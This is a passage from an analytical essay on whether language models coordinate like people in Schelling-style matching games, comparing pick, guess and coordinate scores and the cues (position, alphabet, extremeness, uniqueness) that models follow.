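| Letter | a (27.3%) | e (50.1%) | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Flower | Rose (70.9%) | Rose (93.5%) | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Car manufacturer | Toyota (92.1%) | Toyota (97.8%) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| City | Tokyo (44.7%) | Paris (53.3%) | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Athlete | LeBron James (67.6%) | LeBron James (37.0%) | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The sceptical argument fits the car question almost perfectly. The models shared a favourite answer and gave it nearly every time, even without a reward. For cities, the favourite changed from Tokyo to Paris, but agreement barely changed because New York also made up 27 per cent of the answers.

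On the athlete question, the models matched less often when they tried to match than they would have by giving their usual answer. When picking freely, they converged on LeBron James. When they were rewarded for matching, a third of their answers were Lionel Messi, and Cristiano Ronaldo and Michael Jordan each made up about 13 per cent. Some models may have reasoned that a partner would think of the most famous athlete in the world, but disagreed about who that is.

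### The number 1 and the letter "e"

The best evidence against the stronger sceptical conclusion comes from questions where the models switched from their usual answer to the same new one. They chose the number 1 only 5.8 per cent of the time when picking freely, making it their fourth most common choice, but 78.8 per cent of the time when rewarded for matching. The letter "e" rose from fifth place, at 7.8 per cent, to first, at 50.1 per cent.

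Shared defaults cannot explain either change, because if the models had only repeated their defaults, 7 and "a" would still have been the most common answers, with 1 and "e" well behind. A simple rule singles out each new answer, since 1 is the smallest positive whole number and "e" is the most common letter in English text. Ballestero and colleagues take this as a sign that Schelling salience plays a role. The models might instead have expected a partner to think of 1 first, in which case they were wrong about what models choose freely. The data cannot rule this out without a guess version.

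The letter question also shows how a sensible rule can fail. The first letter of the alphabet stands out as clearly as the most common one, and 46.3 per cent of the answers were "a". Because the answers split almost evenly between the two letters, players drawn from the whole pool match less than half the time.

A sceptic can adapt the argument to these results. A default may depend on the prompt, and a model that has learned from many discussions of matching games may have learned that 1 is the usual answer in them. The match would still come from a shared habit, but only a prompt about matching would bring it out. This version is much harder to refute, partly because it applies to people as well: someone who says heads because they once read about Schelling's experiment is also relying on a habit. It also drops the assumption that the reward makes no difference to the answers.

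A good test would use games that are unlikely to appear in the training text. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* comes fairly close. It uses very simple environments from research on zero-shot coordination, in which agents play with a partner they have never practised with. Even strong models failed to coordinate. They reasoned poorly about their partner and did not use the meanings of words, which could have helped them match. This suggests that success on familiar questions about things like flowers and cities may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

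### What the models wrote before answering

A model's written reasoning might reveal whether it was thinking about its partner. The experimenter behind *Can LLMs Coordinate?* relied on this reasoning in replying to the commenter. When asked to name an island, Claude had written that it needed an answer other models would converge on, and it called this a Schelling point, a term the prompt did not contain.

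In one of two analyses of the models' reasoning, Ballestero and colleagues kept only sentences with words such as "popular", "rare" or "random". They used an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to classify each sentence as favouring or rejecting salient, obscure or random answers. Most of the sentences from the picking treatment favoured salient answers, and the share was even higher when models were rewarded for matching. These results are weak evidence about strategy, since a model can favour a popular answer with or without a partner in mind.

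The other analysis is more relevant to the dispute. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each complete text into one of eight categories, including primary, secondary and Schelling salience, deliberate obscurity, random choice, and "not mentioned" for texts that mentioned no strategy. Its prompt included the question's topic and a general description of the experiment, but not the treatment or which model had written the text.

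In the picking treatment, the most common categories were "not mentioned" and primary salience. When matching was rewarded, the most common were secondary and Schelling salience. The share of texts in the strategic categories rose by 68 percentage points, while the agreement rate rose by 14 points.

The gap has more ordinary possible explanations than strategic thinking that isn't reflected in the choices. Agreement started at 58 per cent, so it could have risen by 42 points at most. A model's reasoning can also change without changing its answer. For example, a model might name Toyota out of habit when picking, and name it when matching because a partner probably will. Its reasoning would then fall into a different category, but the agreement rate would stay the same.

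The strategic categories were also unlikely to appear in the picking treatment, because its prompt mentions no partner and several models wrote nothing at all. But a text that merely restates the coordination prompt and concludes that a common answer is best looks strategic. A large part of the 68 points therefore probably comes from models understanding the instructions and writing about them.

### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

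A model's written reasoning may consider the partner carefully and still have had no influence on the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires that the steps be causally relevant and that the conclusion depend on them. If replacing an assertion with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, the assertion played no part. In a matching game, an experimenter could change "the other model will probably choose Paris" to "the other model will probably choose Tokyo" and check whether the answer changes. Ballestero and colleagues did not run such a test, but they cite earlier work, which one of them co-wrote, that established a causal link between models' written reasoning and their actions in a different setting.

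In experiments on other tasks, the influence of written reasoning varies widely. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions written by Google's Gemma 2 9B, altered one step, cut off everything after it and had the model continue. On school mathematics, where the model was usually right, only 3.9 per cent of the continuations followed the altered step to a wrong answer. On a set of harder reasoning problems, 40.9 per cent did. Naming a city is easy, which suggests that the reasoning may matter little. But the comparison is loose, because a matching game has no correct answer that the model could reach by another route, as it can in mathematics.

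A model acting as judge may also have trouble telling which parts of a text mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each reasoning step by restarting the model many times from that point and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two steps in which the model checked its own work looked almost equally important, but one made no difference and the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Capable judges found the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell far short of the accuracy that the measurement noise allowed. Ballestero and colleagues gave their judge the easier job of labelling what a text was about, and its labels may well be accurate without identifying what decided the answer.

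Their data give two more reasons for caution. When the prompt described the partner as using an identical copy of the model, far more of the texts fell under Schelling salience, yet agreement rose by less than 2 points. GPT-4o wrote almost no reasoning in either treatment, and its self-agreement still rose from 0.54 to 0.74, so a model can respond to the reward without written reasoning. This result also counts against the idea that the instruction to think thoroughly caused the whole rise, at least if "thinking" means writing more text before the answer.

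### How much the defaults explain

Shared defaults would have produced most of the matching on their own. But the 72 per cent can't be divided into 58 points from defaults and 14 from coordination, because the role of defaults varied by question. On the number question, the models usually prefer 7, so that preference doesn't explain their matches on 1. On the car question, nearly every match would have happened without any attempt to coordinate. On the athlete question, the pooled answers would have matched more often if the models had kept to their defaults.

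The models also responded to the reward. Self-agreement rose in 12 of the 16 models, and the two answers that best show this response were ones the models rarely gave when picking freely. The size of the effect is less certain because the prompts differed in more than the reward. The change in self-agreement ranged from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 37. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models worked out what a partner would do or had learned which answers people give in matching games.

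## Models and people on the same questions

Ballestero and colleagues could not determine why models switched to the number 1 because they did not include a guess version of their questions. Aharon and colleagues gave models all three versions of questions that Bardsley and colleagues had already asked people, so models and people can be compared on the same lists and tasks.

### The human experiments

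Bardsley and colleagues ran one experiment in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, with around 50 participants. Aharon and colleagues use 14 questions from each experiment. Each question offers a short list of options, such as Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening.

These are the average scores on the normalised coordination index (NCI), where random choice scores about 1:

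| People in | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

The Nottingham questions that Aharon and colleagues quote all have five options. If the rest do too, two Nottingham participants agreed 24 per cent of the time when choosing freely and 44 per cent when trying to match.

Cognitive hierarchy theory and team reasoning both allow people to match more often when they try, but they make different predictions about the guess task. If people match by predicting each other's free choices, guessing and coordinating are the same problem and should produce about equal scores. In Nottingham the two scores were nearly equal, with the guess score about four-fifths of the way from the pick score to the coordinate score. People therefore seem to have known fairly well which answers were popular and to have used that knowledge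 when they had to match.

In Amsterdam, people's guesses about what a partner would choose matched only slightly more often than their own picks did, but their answers matched much more often when they tried to coordinate. Guessing produced only about a fifth of the rise in matching between picking and coordinating. People probably used some other way to settle on an answer, as team reasoning predicts. Aharon and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort the options by type. People in Amsterdam leaned towards extreme options when picking and guessing, but when coordinating they leaned towards the one option that lacked a property the others shared.

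Bardsley and colleagues reported strong support for team reasoning in one experiment and for cognitive hierarchy theory in the other. They concluded, partly from questionnaires, that the way people reason depends on the context of the decision. Each city had its own list of questions, and the lists may matter more than the people, so the result does not establish a difference between the Dutch and the English.

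*Focal Points Revisited* (2017) compares team reasoning with a simpler explanation, in which players give the best reply to a partner who chooses at random. That explanation can matter when some matches pay more than others. It cannot explain why people converge on one option when every match pays the same, because every option is then equally likely to match a random partner.

### Putting the questions to models

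Aharon and colleagues posted their paper in January 2026 and later revised it. The revised version lists 24 models: seven Llama models, twelve Qwen models, two open-weight GPT-oss models from OpenAI, and three models available only through their developers' servers (GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro).

The main analysis uses seven of the open-weight models, chosen partly because outsiders can read their full written reasoning. Three are Llama models with 70 billion parameters, two are Qwen models with 72 billion, and the other two are GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. The open-weight models ran at their standard settings, including temperature.

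The plain prompt for each task lists the options with a number of points beside each one. In the example that Aharon and colleagues print, every option is worth 10 points. The tasks differ as follows:

- **Pick.** The model earns the points shown on the option it chooses, and nobody else's decision matters.
- **Guess.** The model has another language model as its partner. It earns the points only if it correctly guesses what the partner chooses.
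- **Coordinate.** The model again has another language model as its partner. Both earn the points if they choose the same option, and neither earns anything if they don't.

Unlike Ballestero and colleagues' coordination prompt, none of the three prompts includes a request for extra thought. The guess prompt is also contradictory. It keeps a sentence from the pick prompt under which the model gets the points on whatever option it chooses, but then adds that a wrong guess earns nothing. A model that relied on the first rule would have treated the guess task as a free choice.

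Each model answered each question 90 times per task. The scores below are averages over the 14 questions in each city, with the three large Llama models pooled into one set and the two large Qwen models into another.

### Scores with the plain prompt

The figures in brackets show how far each set of models was ahead of people on the same task, or behind them.

| City and task | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
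| Amsterdam, pick | 2.02 (+0.90) | 1.77 (+0.65) |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.79 (+0.52) | 1.82 (+0.55) |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 2.24 (+0.39) | 1.92 (+0.07) |
| Nottingham, pick | 2.21 (+1.01) | 1.99 (+0.79) |
| Nottingham, guess | 2.01 (+0.03) | 2.11 (+0.13) |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.50 (+0.32) | 2.14 (−0.04) |

In both cities and for both sets of models, the lead over people is largest in the pick task, where nobody was asked to match. People scored close to 1 because their tastes differ, which is not a fault in a free choice. The models scored close to 2 because two or three programs answered the same question many times and their answers varied less. It is therefore odd that Aharon and colleagues describe this result as models outperforming humans.

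On the coordinate task, where matching is the goal, Llama still outscored people by 0.39 in Amsterdam and 0.32 in Nottingham, and Qwen was level with people. Differences of about 0.1 mean little because each average covers only 14 questions. On one Nottingham question, people scored 4.33 when coordinating and models scored 2.71, and that gap alone moves the average by 0.12.

People's scores rose much more than the models' when the task changed from picking to coordinating. People gained 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while Llama gained 0.22 and 0.29 and Qwen gained 0.15 in each city. The models' higher starting scores do not explain the difference. If every Nottingham list has five options, the maximum score is 5, and people there gained about 26 per cent of the points still available to them, compared with 10 per cent for Llama and 5 per cent for Qwen.

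In Ballestero and colleagues' open questions, the models gained a larger share of what was available than people did. Several things could explain the contrast. The studies used different models, lists may leave less room for an answer like the number 1, and Ballestero and colleagues asked for careful thought only when there was a partner.

The table gives exact scores only for models from 2024, which are far behind current ones. Aharon and colleagues plot the results of GPT 5.4 and the two Gemini models but do not report exact scores for them.

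### What the small changes suggest

Aharon and colleagues do not use these scores to decide between cognitive hierarchy theory and team reasoning in models. The following is a tentative inference from the averages, since two tasks can have the same score but quite different answers.

Under cognitive hierarchy theory, a player who knows which option is most popular in free choice should name it both when guessing and when coordinating. The guess and coordinate scores should then be about equal and clearly higher than the pick score, because everyone who used to choose something else now names the favourite. Qwen's guess and coordinate scores were close, differing by 0.10 in Amsterdam and 0.03 in Nottingham, but its guess score was only 0.05 and 0.12 higher than its pick score. Llama's score fell from pick to guess in both cities, by 0.23 and 0.20. These results show little sign that the models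 worked out what was popular and converged on it, as people in Nottingham apparently did.

Team reasoning predicts a higher score for coordinating than for guessing. Llama shows this gap in both cities, at 0.45 and 0.49, not far from the 0.58 for people in Amsterdam. This is the best evidence for team reasoning in the table, but it is weak because the conflicting promises in the guess prompt may have lowered the guess score and because Qwen hardly shows the gap.

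The least interesting explanation is that the task often had little effect on the models' answers. Because each list appeared in only three random orders, a program that always picks the first of five options would score about 2.3 on all three tasks, and the models' Nottingham scores are all between 1.99 and 2.50. Position cannot fully explain the answers, since on some questions the models split between two particular answers regardless of the order. But on at least one question they picked the first option almost every time.

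Models with flat scores may still have been trying to coordinate. The prompts do not mention that the order of the options changes from run to run, so a model that assumes its partner sees the same list can reasonably choose the first option. Aharon and colleagues found models giving this reason in their written reasoning. The rule would match every time if both players saw the same order, but here it could only reach about 2.3, so an attempt to coordinate by position would be hard to distinguish from no attempt.

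### Who did better in Nottingham

The paper's main text and table appear inconsistent about Nottingham. In the text, Aharon and colleagues write that people clearly outperform models there on the guess and coordinate tasks. In the table, the Llama and Qwen models both score slightly higher than people on the guess task. On the coordinate task, Llama scores 2.50 to people's 2.18, and Qwen scores 0.04 lower than people.

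Most of the conflict comes from pooling. The claim in the main text refers to a chart that combines all seven models from three families, whereas the table combines models only within a family. If each of the seven contributes equally, about 65 per cent of the pairs drawn from the combined pool come from different families. Suppose that models of one family match at an NCI of 2.3 and models of different families at 1.5. The combined pool would then score about 1.8, which is below the human 2.18, even though each family on its own would beat people. (The 1.5 is made up for the example, as the paper prints no score for pairs of families.)

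So people can beat a mixed group of models and lose to a group of closely related ones. In the appendix, however, Aharon and colleagues write that people still outperform models in Nottingham on the guess and coordinate tasks even when the models come from the same family. The scores in the table do not support this for Llama on either task, or for Qwen on the guess task. It may be true of GPT-oss, whose plain-prompt scores appear only in a chart. For Llama and Qwen, the table is a better guide than the appendix's claim, and it shows Llama ahead of people and Qwen level with them.

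The combined chart is the better guide for a mixture of models, and the scores within a family are better for several copies of one model.

### Mixing people's answers with a model's

A person and a model might not match each other even if people and models both score high, since each group could converge on a different option. To test this, Aharon and colleagues drew 50 human answers, 50 answers from GPT-oss-120B, and 50 from the two sets combined, then compared the combined group's NCI with that of people alone.

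With the plain prompt, adding the model's answers lowered the coordinate score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham, leaving the combined group at about 1.31 in both cities. On the guess task, the score fell by 0.17 in Amsterdam and 0.68 in Nottingham. On the pick task, it changed little, rising by 0.09 in Amsterdam and falling by 0.19 in Nottingham, but people's free choices had hardly agreed to begin with.

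These figures understate the problem for a person paired with a model, because the combined group still contains many pairs of two people and many pairs of two model answers. If half the answers come from each side, a quarter of the pairs are two people, a quarter are two model runs and half are mixed. Writing H for the NCI of people, G for that of GPT-oss-120B, X for that of mixed pairs and M for the combined group:

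M = H/4 + G/4 + X/2

Solving for the mixed pairs gives X = (4M − H − G)/2. The paper does not print G, but it cannot be much below 1, because no set of answers agrees with itself less often than random choice except through sampling error. Setting G to 1 therefore gives roughly the highest value that X could have:

| City and task | People alone | Combined group | Mixed pairs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
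| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 1.31 | 1.03 |

In Nottingham, a person and GPT-oss-120B who were both trying to match would have done no better than chance, while two people matched more than twice as often as chance. Random variation in samples of 50 answers could probably shift these limits by a tenth or two, which would not change the conclusion.

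The true values are probably lower. If GPT-oss-120B agreed with itself about as often as the Llama and Qwen sets did, with an NCI near 2, mixed pairs would score about 0.7 in Amsterdam and 0.5 in Nottingham. Mixed pairs can score below 1 when people and models are each fairly consistent but prefer different options. On one Nottingham list, for example, most people trying to match chose to win money, while the models most often chose to win chocolate.

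Aharon and colleagues combined stored answers from people and models, so no person played against a model. The human answers are at least 18 years old, since Bardsley and colleagues reported the experiments in a 2008 discussion paper. In Aharon and colleagues' Bargaining Table game, where the players' interests partly conflict, a model plays against recorded human moves, not a live person.

Stored answers allow every human answer to be compared with every model answer without further experiments. However, each side was trying to match its own kind, since the people expected a human partner and the plain prompt gave GPT-oss-120B another language model as its partner. A person told that the partner was a language model might give up a local favourite for something more widely known, and a model told that its partner was from Nottingham might do the opposite. Live play would be needed to find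 out whether such adjustments help the pair match or make them miss.

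## The cues that models follow

People in Nottingham and GPT-oss-120B seem to have favoured different options when they tried to match a partner's choice, so different features must have attracted them. The lists of options are short enough that we can sometimes work out which ones.

### Four cues in one list

Computer scientists studied what makes an option stand out well before today's language models. Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster (2000), in *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions*, looked for criteria that would let automated agents find focal points in any domain without communicating. They tried one approach based on decision theory and another based on step-logic, which tracks how much reasoning an agent has done. Their simulations on randomly generated problems suggested that focal points are an effective rule of thumb for coordination.

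Aharon and colleagues take four cues from this work. One Nottingham question, which offers the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, contains an example of each:

| Cue | What it picks out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | The only option with some property | 1979, the only prime number |
| Uniqueness complement | The only option without some property | 2000, the only year that does not begin with 19 |
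| Centrality | The middle option, with the others arranged evenly around it | 1980, with two earlier years and two later ones |
| Extremeness | The option with the most or the least of something | 1978, the earliest year, or 2000, the latest |

The first two cues are hard to distinguish. The year 2000 is both the only one that does not begin with 19 and the only one that begins with 2. A bigger problem with uniqueness is that almost any option is the only one with some property. In this list, 1980 is the only multiple of 3 and 1981 is the only multiple of 7. Uniqueness helps two players coordinate only if they think of the same property, just as Bacharach's wavy block helps only players who both notice the grain.

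### Sorting the answers by cue

GPT-5.2 sorted the options by four cues, and an answer could fall under more than one. This sorting showed that people in Amsterdam changed cues between tasks. It also covers the answers of people in Nottingham and of GPT-oss-120B at its high reasoning setting.

| | People | GPT-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Extremeness when picking and guessing, uniqueness complement when coordinating | Spread fairly evenly, with less use of uniqueness |
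| Nottingham | Every cue except uniqueness complement | Mostly centrality |

Aharon and colleagues suggest that the preference for central options helps explain why models did worse in Nottingham, where people followed other cues.

The sorting is decent evidence that people and GPT-oss-120B chose different kinds of options. It is much weaker evidence about why, for several reasons:

- One model did all the sorting. In a separate experiment, Aharon and colleagues asked two models whether missing hikers had turned up near a notable feature of the landscape. One model said yes in 36 of 65 cases and the other in 19, so a different sorter might well have produced a different table.
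- OpenAI made both GPT-5.2 and GPT-oss-120B. If the two have a similar sense of what stands out, the sorter may have described GPT-oss-120B's choices more neatly than people's.
- An answer can belong to several groups. Someone who chooses 2000 counts towards uniqueness complement and extremeness, and perhaps uniqueness as well, whatever their actual reason was.
- It is unclear what centrality means for a list with no natural order, such as a list of prizes. Aharon and colleagues themselves attribute the choice of 2000 to "centrality and uniqueness" at one point, although it is the last of the five years.

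The result also fits poorly with another of their findings, that GPT-oss-120B's long arguments often ended in an arbitrary choice by position, such as the first option in a shuffled list. A player who chooses this way ignores centrality and picks each kind of option in proportion to how often it appears in the lists. If GPT-5.2 labelled many of the Nottingham options as central, some of the model's apparent preference could come from the makeup of the lists. A comparison with random choice would have shown how much.

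### Where people and models part

Results for individual questions are more informative than the totals. The last column of the table below gives the option that differs most obviously from the rest.

| Options | People's favourite | Models' favourite | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two answers | None |
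| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Whichever came first | Ontario |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979 | 2000 |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing, a trophy | Money | Chocolate | Nothing |

For the years, people's favourite is their answer in the guess task. For the other lists, it is their answer both when guessing and when trying to match. These questions are not typical of the set, because Aharon and colleagues chose them to explain differences, and three of them (the days, the states and the prizes) had the largest gaps in Nottingham.

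None of the four cues leads to Saturday night. Friday lunchtime is the only lunchtime, Monday morning the only morning and Wednesday evening the only evening, but Saturday night shares its time of day with Sunday night. People probably chose it because many of them go out then and could expect others to think of that too. This is secondary salience, and it depends on knowing how people spend their week. The models chose Saturday night nearly every time when a prompt asked them to answer as someone from Nottingham, so they have that knowledge but didn't use it without such a prompt.

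When people tried to match on a question with five options, including Florida and Ontario, their NCI was 2.88, which means that two of them agreed about 58 per cent of the time. Roughly 70 to 75 per cent must have chosen Florida, which Aharon and colleagues attribute to its fame as a holiday destination. Florida also has the largest population of the five, so the choice could be classed as extremeness. Ontario, a Canadian province, was the odd one out, but people passed over it, much as Gneezy and Rottenstreich's students passed over Shanghai when the other options were famous presidents. The models chose by the options' position rather than by what the options were.

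When a prompt recommended the most different option, the models switched to Ontario and reached an NCI of 2.86, almost exactly the human score. But a person paired with a model would still usually have failed to match, because people were choosing Florida.

Among the five years, a model that chose 1979 followed uniqueness, since 1979 is the only prime. Two models may well match this way, because each can check five numbers for primes and may predict that the other will do the same. Hardly any people would check for primes. People chose 2000 by following uniqueness or extremeness, and it was probably easier to find because both cues point to it.

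People's other popular years were 1981 and 1980. Aharon and colleagues suspect a link to events in Nottingham or to its sports teams. A simpler possibility is that the participants were students, many of them born around then, which would fit if the sessions took place in the early 2000s. Aharon and colleagues also describe the free choices inconsistently, saying first that people mostly picked 2000 and then that most favoured 1981.

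The prizes show the clearest difference in how people and models respond to the task:

| NCI on the prize question | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.46 | 3.58 | 4.33 |
| Models | 2.80 | 1.89 | 2.71 |

When people picked freely, their choices were scattered. When they had to match, their score of 4.33 implies that about 93 per cent chose money. The guess score shows that they already expected others to want money. They therefore matched on money more because of what they believed about each other than because of their own free choices.

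The models matched slightly better when they were not asked to. When choosing freely, they usually picked chocolate or money, and when trying to match, they mostly picked chocolate. None of the four cues obviously favours chocolate, and Aharon and colleagues offer no explanation. It may simply be a default that the models kept when the task changed.

The paper suggests that people chose money because it has some distinctive attribute, but its own test counts against this. When the models were told to choose the most distinctive option, their favourite became "win nothing", the only option without a prize. Their coordination score rose to 3.25, but they had moved to an option that people did not choose.

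In three of these four lists, people's answer came from shared knowledge of what is popular, which the four cues leave out. Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2010), in *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination*, avoided part of this problem by using machine learning, not just a fixed idea of what stands out, to help an agent predict which of several equally valuable options a person would choose.

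### List order and the alphabet

Position is the easiest cue to use, because every list has a first item, but it helps only players who see the items in the same order.

Sorting the options alphabetically seems to avoid the problem of prompt order, since the result is the same however the prompt lists them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, by Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), includes several games that show when this works. Five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2) each read a description of the game and wrote a short program that could play either role. The experimenters then paired programs from different models. The prompt warned the models that their programs would play with partners written independently.

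In one game, the first player sees which of two levers, blue or red, is correct and sends the second player a signal, either a square or a circle. The second player then chooses a lever. The players need a code that links signals to levers, and nothing in the rules favours one code over the other. The models found several:

- Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order of the prompt, which listed blue before red and square before circle. Its code was square for blue and circle for red.
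- Gemini 3 Pro sorted both lists alphabetically. Circle comes before square, so its code was circle for blue and square for red.
- DeepSeek V3.2 used the signal to show whether the correct lever had changed since the last round.

Each code works perfectly when both partners use it, but the first two always contradict each other. Over ten rounds, programs written by Gemini 3 Pro scored the maximum of 100 when paired with each other, as did programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast. Pairs of programs from different models averaged about 25. The players could have guaranteed themselves 50 by giving up points to reveal the correct lever in every round.

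Two models that both rely on order can also disagree about what the order is. In another game, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can turn on a light or leave it off for the second player, who then guesses the animal. Hayler and colleagues report that some programs put cat before dog and on before off, so a lit bulb means a cat. Others treat off and on as the numbers 0 and 1, so an unlit bulb means a cat. Alphabetical order would also pair off with cat, while the first group's order is the one in which people usually say the words. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, so a pair with opposite codes loses 10 points every time.

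Translation can also reverse alphabetical order. Hayler and colleagues point out that *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. In one of their variants, the light can be blue or red. A program that sorts the English words links cat with blue and dog with red, while one that sorts the German words links *Hund* with *blau* and *Katze* with *rot*, the opposite code. They did not test this mismatch by pairing English programs with German ones, but they did find that translating the game into German changed how some models played it directly, although the payoffs stayed the same.

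The alphabet works much better as a cue when the order is indisputable. In a small card game, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C. The second player sees that move but not the card, then moves. If both play B, they earn 8 whatever the cards are. They earn 10 if the first player uses A and C to reveal the card and the second player understands the code. In one version of the game, either way of matching A and C to the cards can earn 10, and the models' programs converged on A for 1 and C for 2. Pairs of programs from different models averaged 9.53, compared with 8 for both playing B.

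In the original version of the same game, only the reverse code, A for 2 and C for 1, earns 10 every time. Some models found it, while others kept to alphabetical order. The average across different models fell to 6.48, below the 8 they could have guaranteed. Alphabetical order had helped before, but here it did harm because the payoffs favored the opposite choice.

Position can also compete with centrality. In another game, two players each choose a number from 0 to 10, and nearly every match pays 1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program that chose 0, because the first option is the simplest convention. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote one that chose 6, the middle of the range from 2 to 10, which it described as a common human way of meeting. The programs mostly followed position, and those from different models averaged 0.93. The individual models' scores are what we would expect if one of the six DeepSeek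 programs had chosen the middle and all the other programs had chosen the first option.

### A higher payoff against a big red arrow

Hayler and colleagues designed one game that sets two cues against each other. Two players each choose a lever, and they earn something only if they choose the same one. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than any other, and a different lever is marked with a big red arrow.

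The first lever stands out because it is extreme and the second because it is unique. Both players receive the same reward, so neither has a reason to prefer a match that the other dislikes, unlike in the bargaining games with unequal prizes. The only risk is that they follow different cues.

The extra 0.01 hardly affects which lever a player should choose. Suppose players earn a payoff only if they choose the same lever, and the lever with the arrow pays 1 while the other pays 1.01. If the partner chooses the arrow with probability q, choosing it earns q on average, and choosing the other lever earns 1.01 × (1 − q). The arrow is the better choice whenever q is above 1.01/2.01, or about 0.502. A player should therefore almost always choose the lever the partner is more likely to choose, and the difference in payoff matters mainly as a clue to which lever that is.

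Team reasoning favours the 1.01 lever, because "choose the highest payoff" is the rule that works best if both players follow it. The prediction of cognitive hierarchy theory depends on whether an unreflective player notices the arrow or the payoff first.

The models did not agree on an answer either. Gemini 3 Pro was the only one that reliably chose the higher payoff, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs. The other three models switched between the two options. A program by Gemini 3 Pro would therefore never have matched one by Claude Opus 4.5, although each of these models was consistent. The difference between them is too large to be due to chance, even with only six runs per model.

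A second game repeats the conflict with a code in place of a lever. The first player learns which of the columns 1 to 4 is active and chooses a row from A to D. The second player sees the row and has to name the column. The alphabetical code, A for 1, B for 2 and so on, pays 1 each time. A different code, which follows no familiar order, pays 1.01:

| Active column | Row under the alphabetical code | Row under the code that pays 1.01 |
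|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | C | A |
| 4 | D | C |

If the first player uses the alphabetical code and the second uses the other, the second player names the wrong column in all four cases, and the pair earns nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the alphabetical code in three of six runs, so its preference for familiar meanings over payoffs was weaker here than with the arrow. Gemini 3 Pro again followed the payoff.

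These results come from programs that the models wrote in advance, and a model playing directly might choose differently. The results don't show that either cue is the right one, because either would have worked if every model had followed it.

### Favourite numbers

Ballestero and colleagues found that when models tried to match on any positive number, they mostly switched from 7 to 1. Two studies of the numbers models choose without a partner help explain why a favourite number makes a poor focal point.

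*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) describes an experiment in which six models gave a random number from 1 to 10, in 100 separate calls for each setting of language and temperature. Every model chose 7 most often, by a wide margin. GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 chose it in about 80 per cent of all cases, so any two of these three would match at least 64 per cent of the time without trying to coordinate. Most of the other answers were between 4 and 8, and only DeepSeek-R1 occasionally chose 1, 2 or 10.

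The agreement on 7 does not carry over to longer ranges. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares number choices across 33 conditions with instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. For numbers up to 20, the most common answer was 14 in 12 conditions, 13 in eight, 15 in five, 12 in three, and 7 and 17 in two each. If each condition always produced its most common answer, two conditions drawn at random would agree about 21 per cent of the time. For numbers up to 30, the most common answer was 17 in 14 of the 33 conditions.

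These favourites all avoid likely focal points. The tuned models stayed away from both ends of the range and from round numbers. The same study relates this pattern to an older experiment by Kubovy and Psotka, who asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Together with three earlier studies, this gave 1,770 answers, of which 28.4 per cent were 7. Kubovy and Psotka conjectured that 7 feels spontaneous because people rule out the ends, the middle, the even numbers and the multiples of 3. That leaves only 1 and 7, and 1 is next to an end.

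The models share only part of this strategy. Like people, they avoid the ends, but they do not avoid the middle. They also tend to avoid round numbers, which is not part of Kubovy and Psotka's account. Their favourite numbers may differ from people's as well. People are often said to favour 17 between 1 and 20, but it was the models' favourite in only two of the 33 conditions. The claim about people is informal, so this comparison is tentative.

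Two players who want to match need a number that an obvious rule picks out, but a number feels random when no such rule picks it out. Moving from 7 to 1 therefore means seeking extremes instead of avoiding them. Seeking extremes works well for "any positive number", which has only one end. In a range such as 1 to 100, extremeness alone would leave two candidates, 1 and 100. Aharon and colleagues mention both of these, along with 50, a round number near the middle, as the numbers on which people often converge.

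### Words and places

The four cues are less useful for open questions about words. The models split between the letters "e" and "a", which are extreme on different scales, and extremeness leads two players to the same answer only if they have the same scale in mind.

The rose is a focal point because it is the typical flower, not because it is extreme, central or unique. Typicality is close to the opposite of uniqueness, yet the codebook that Ballestero and colleagues wrote for classifying the models' reasoning puts both under Schelling salience. That category includes canonical examples as well as the largest or oldest member and anything "unique", "special" or "distinguishable". Reasoning that picks the rose as the standard flower would therefore receive the same label as reasoning that picks Tianjin as the only city. The labels can show that a model was looking for a focal point, but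 not which kind of cue it used to find one.

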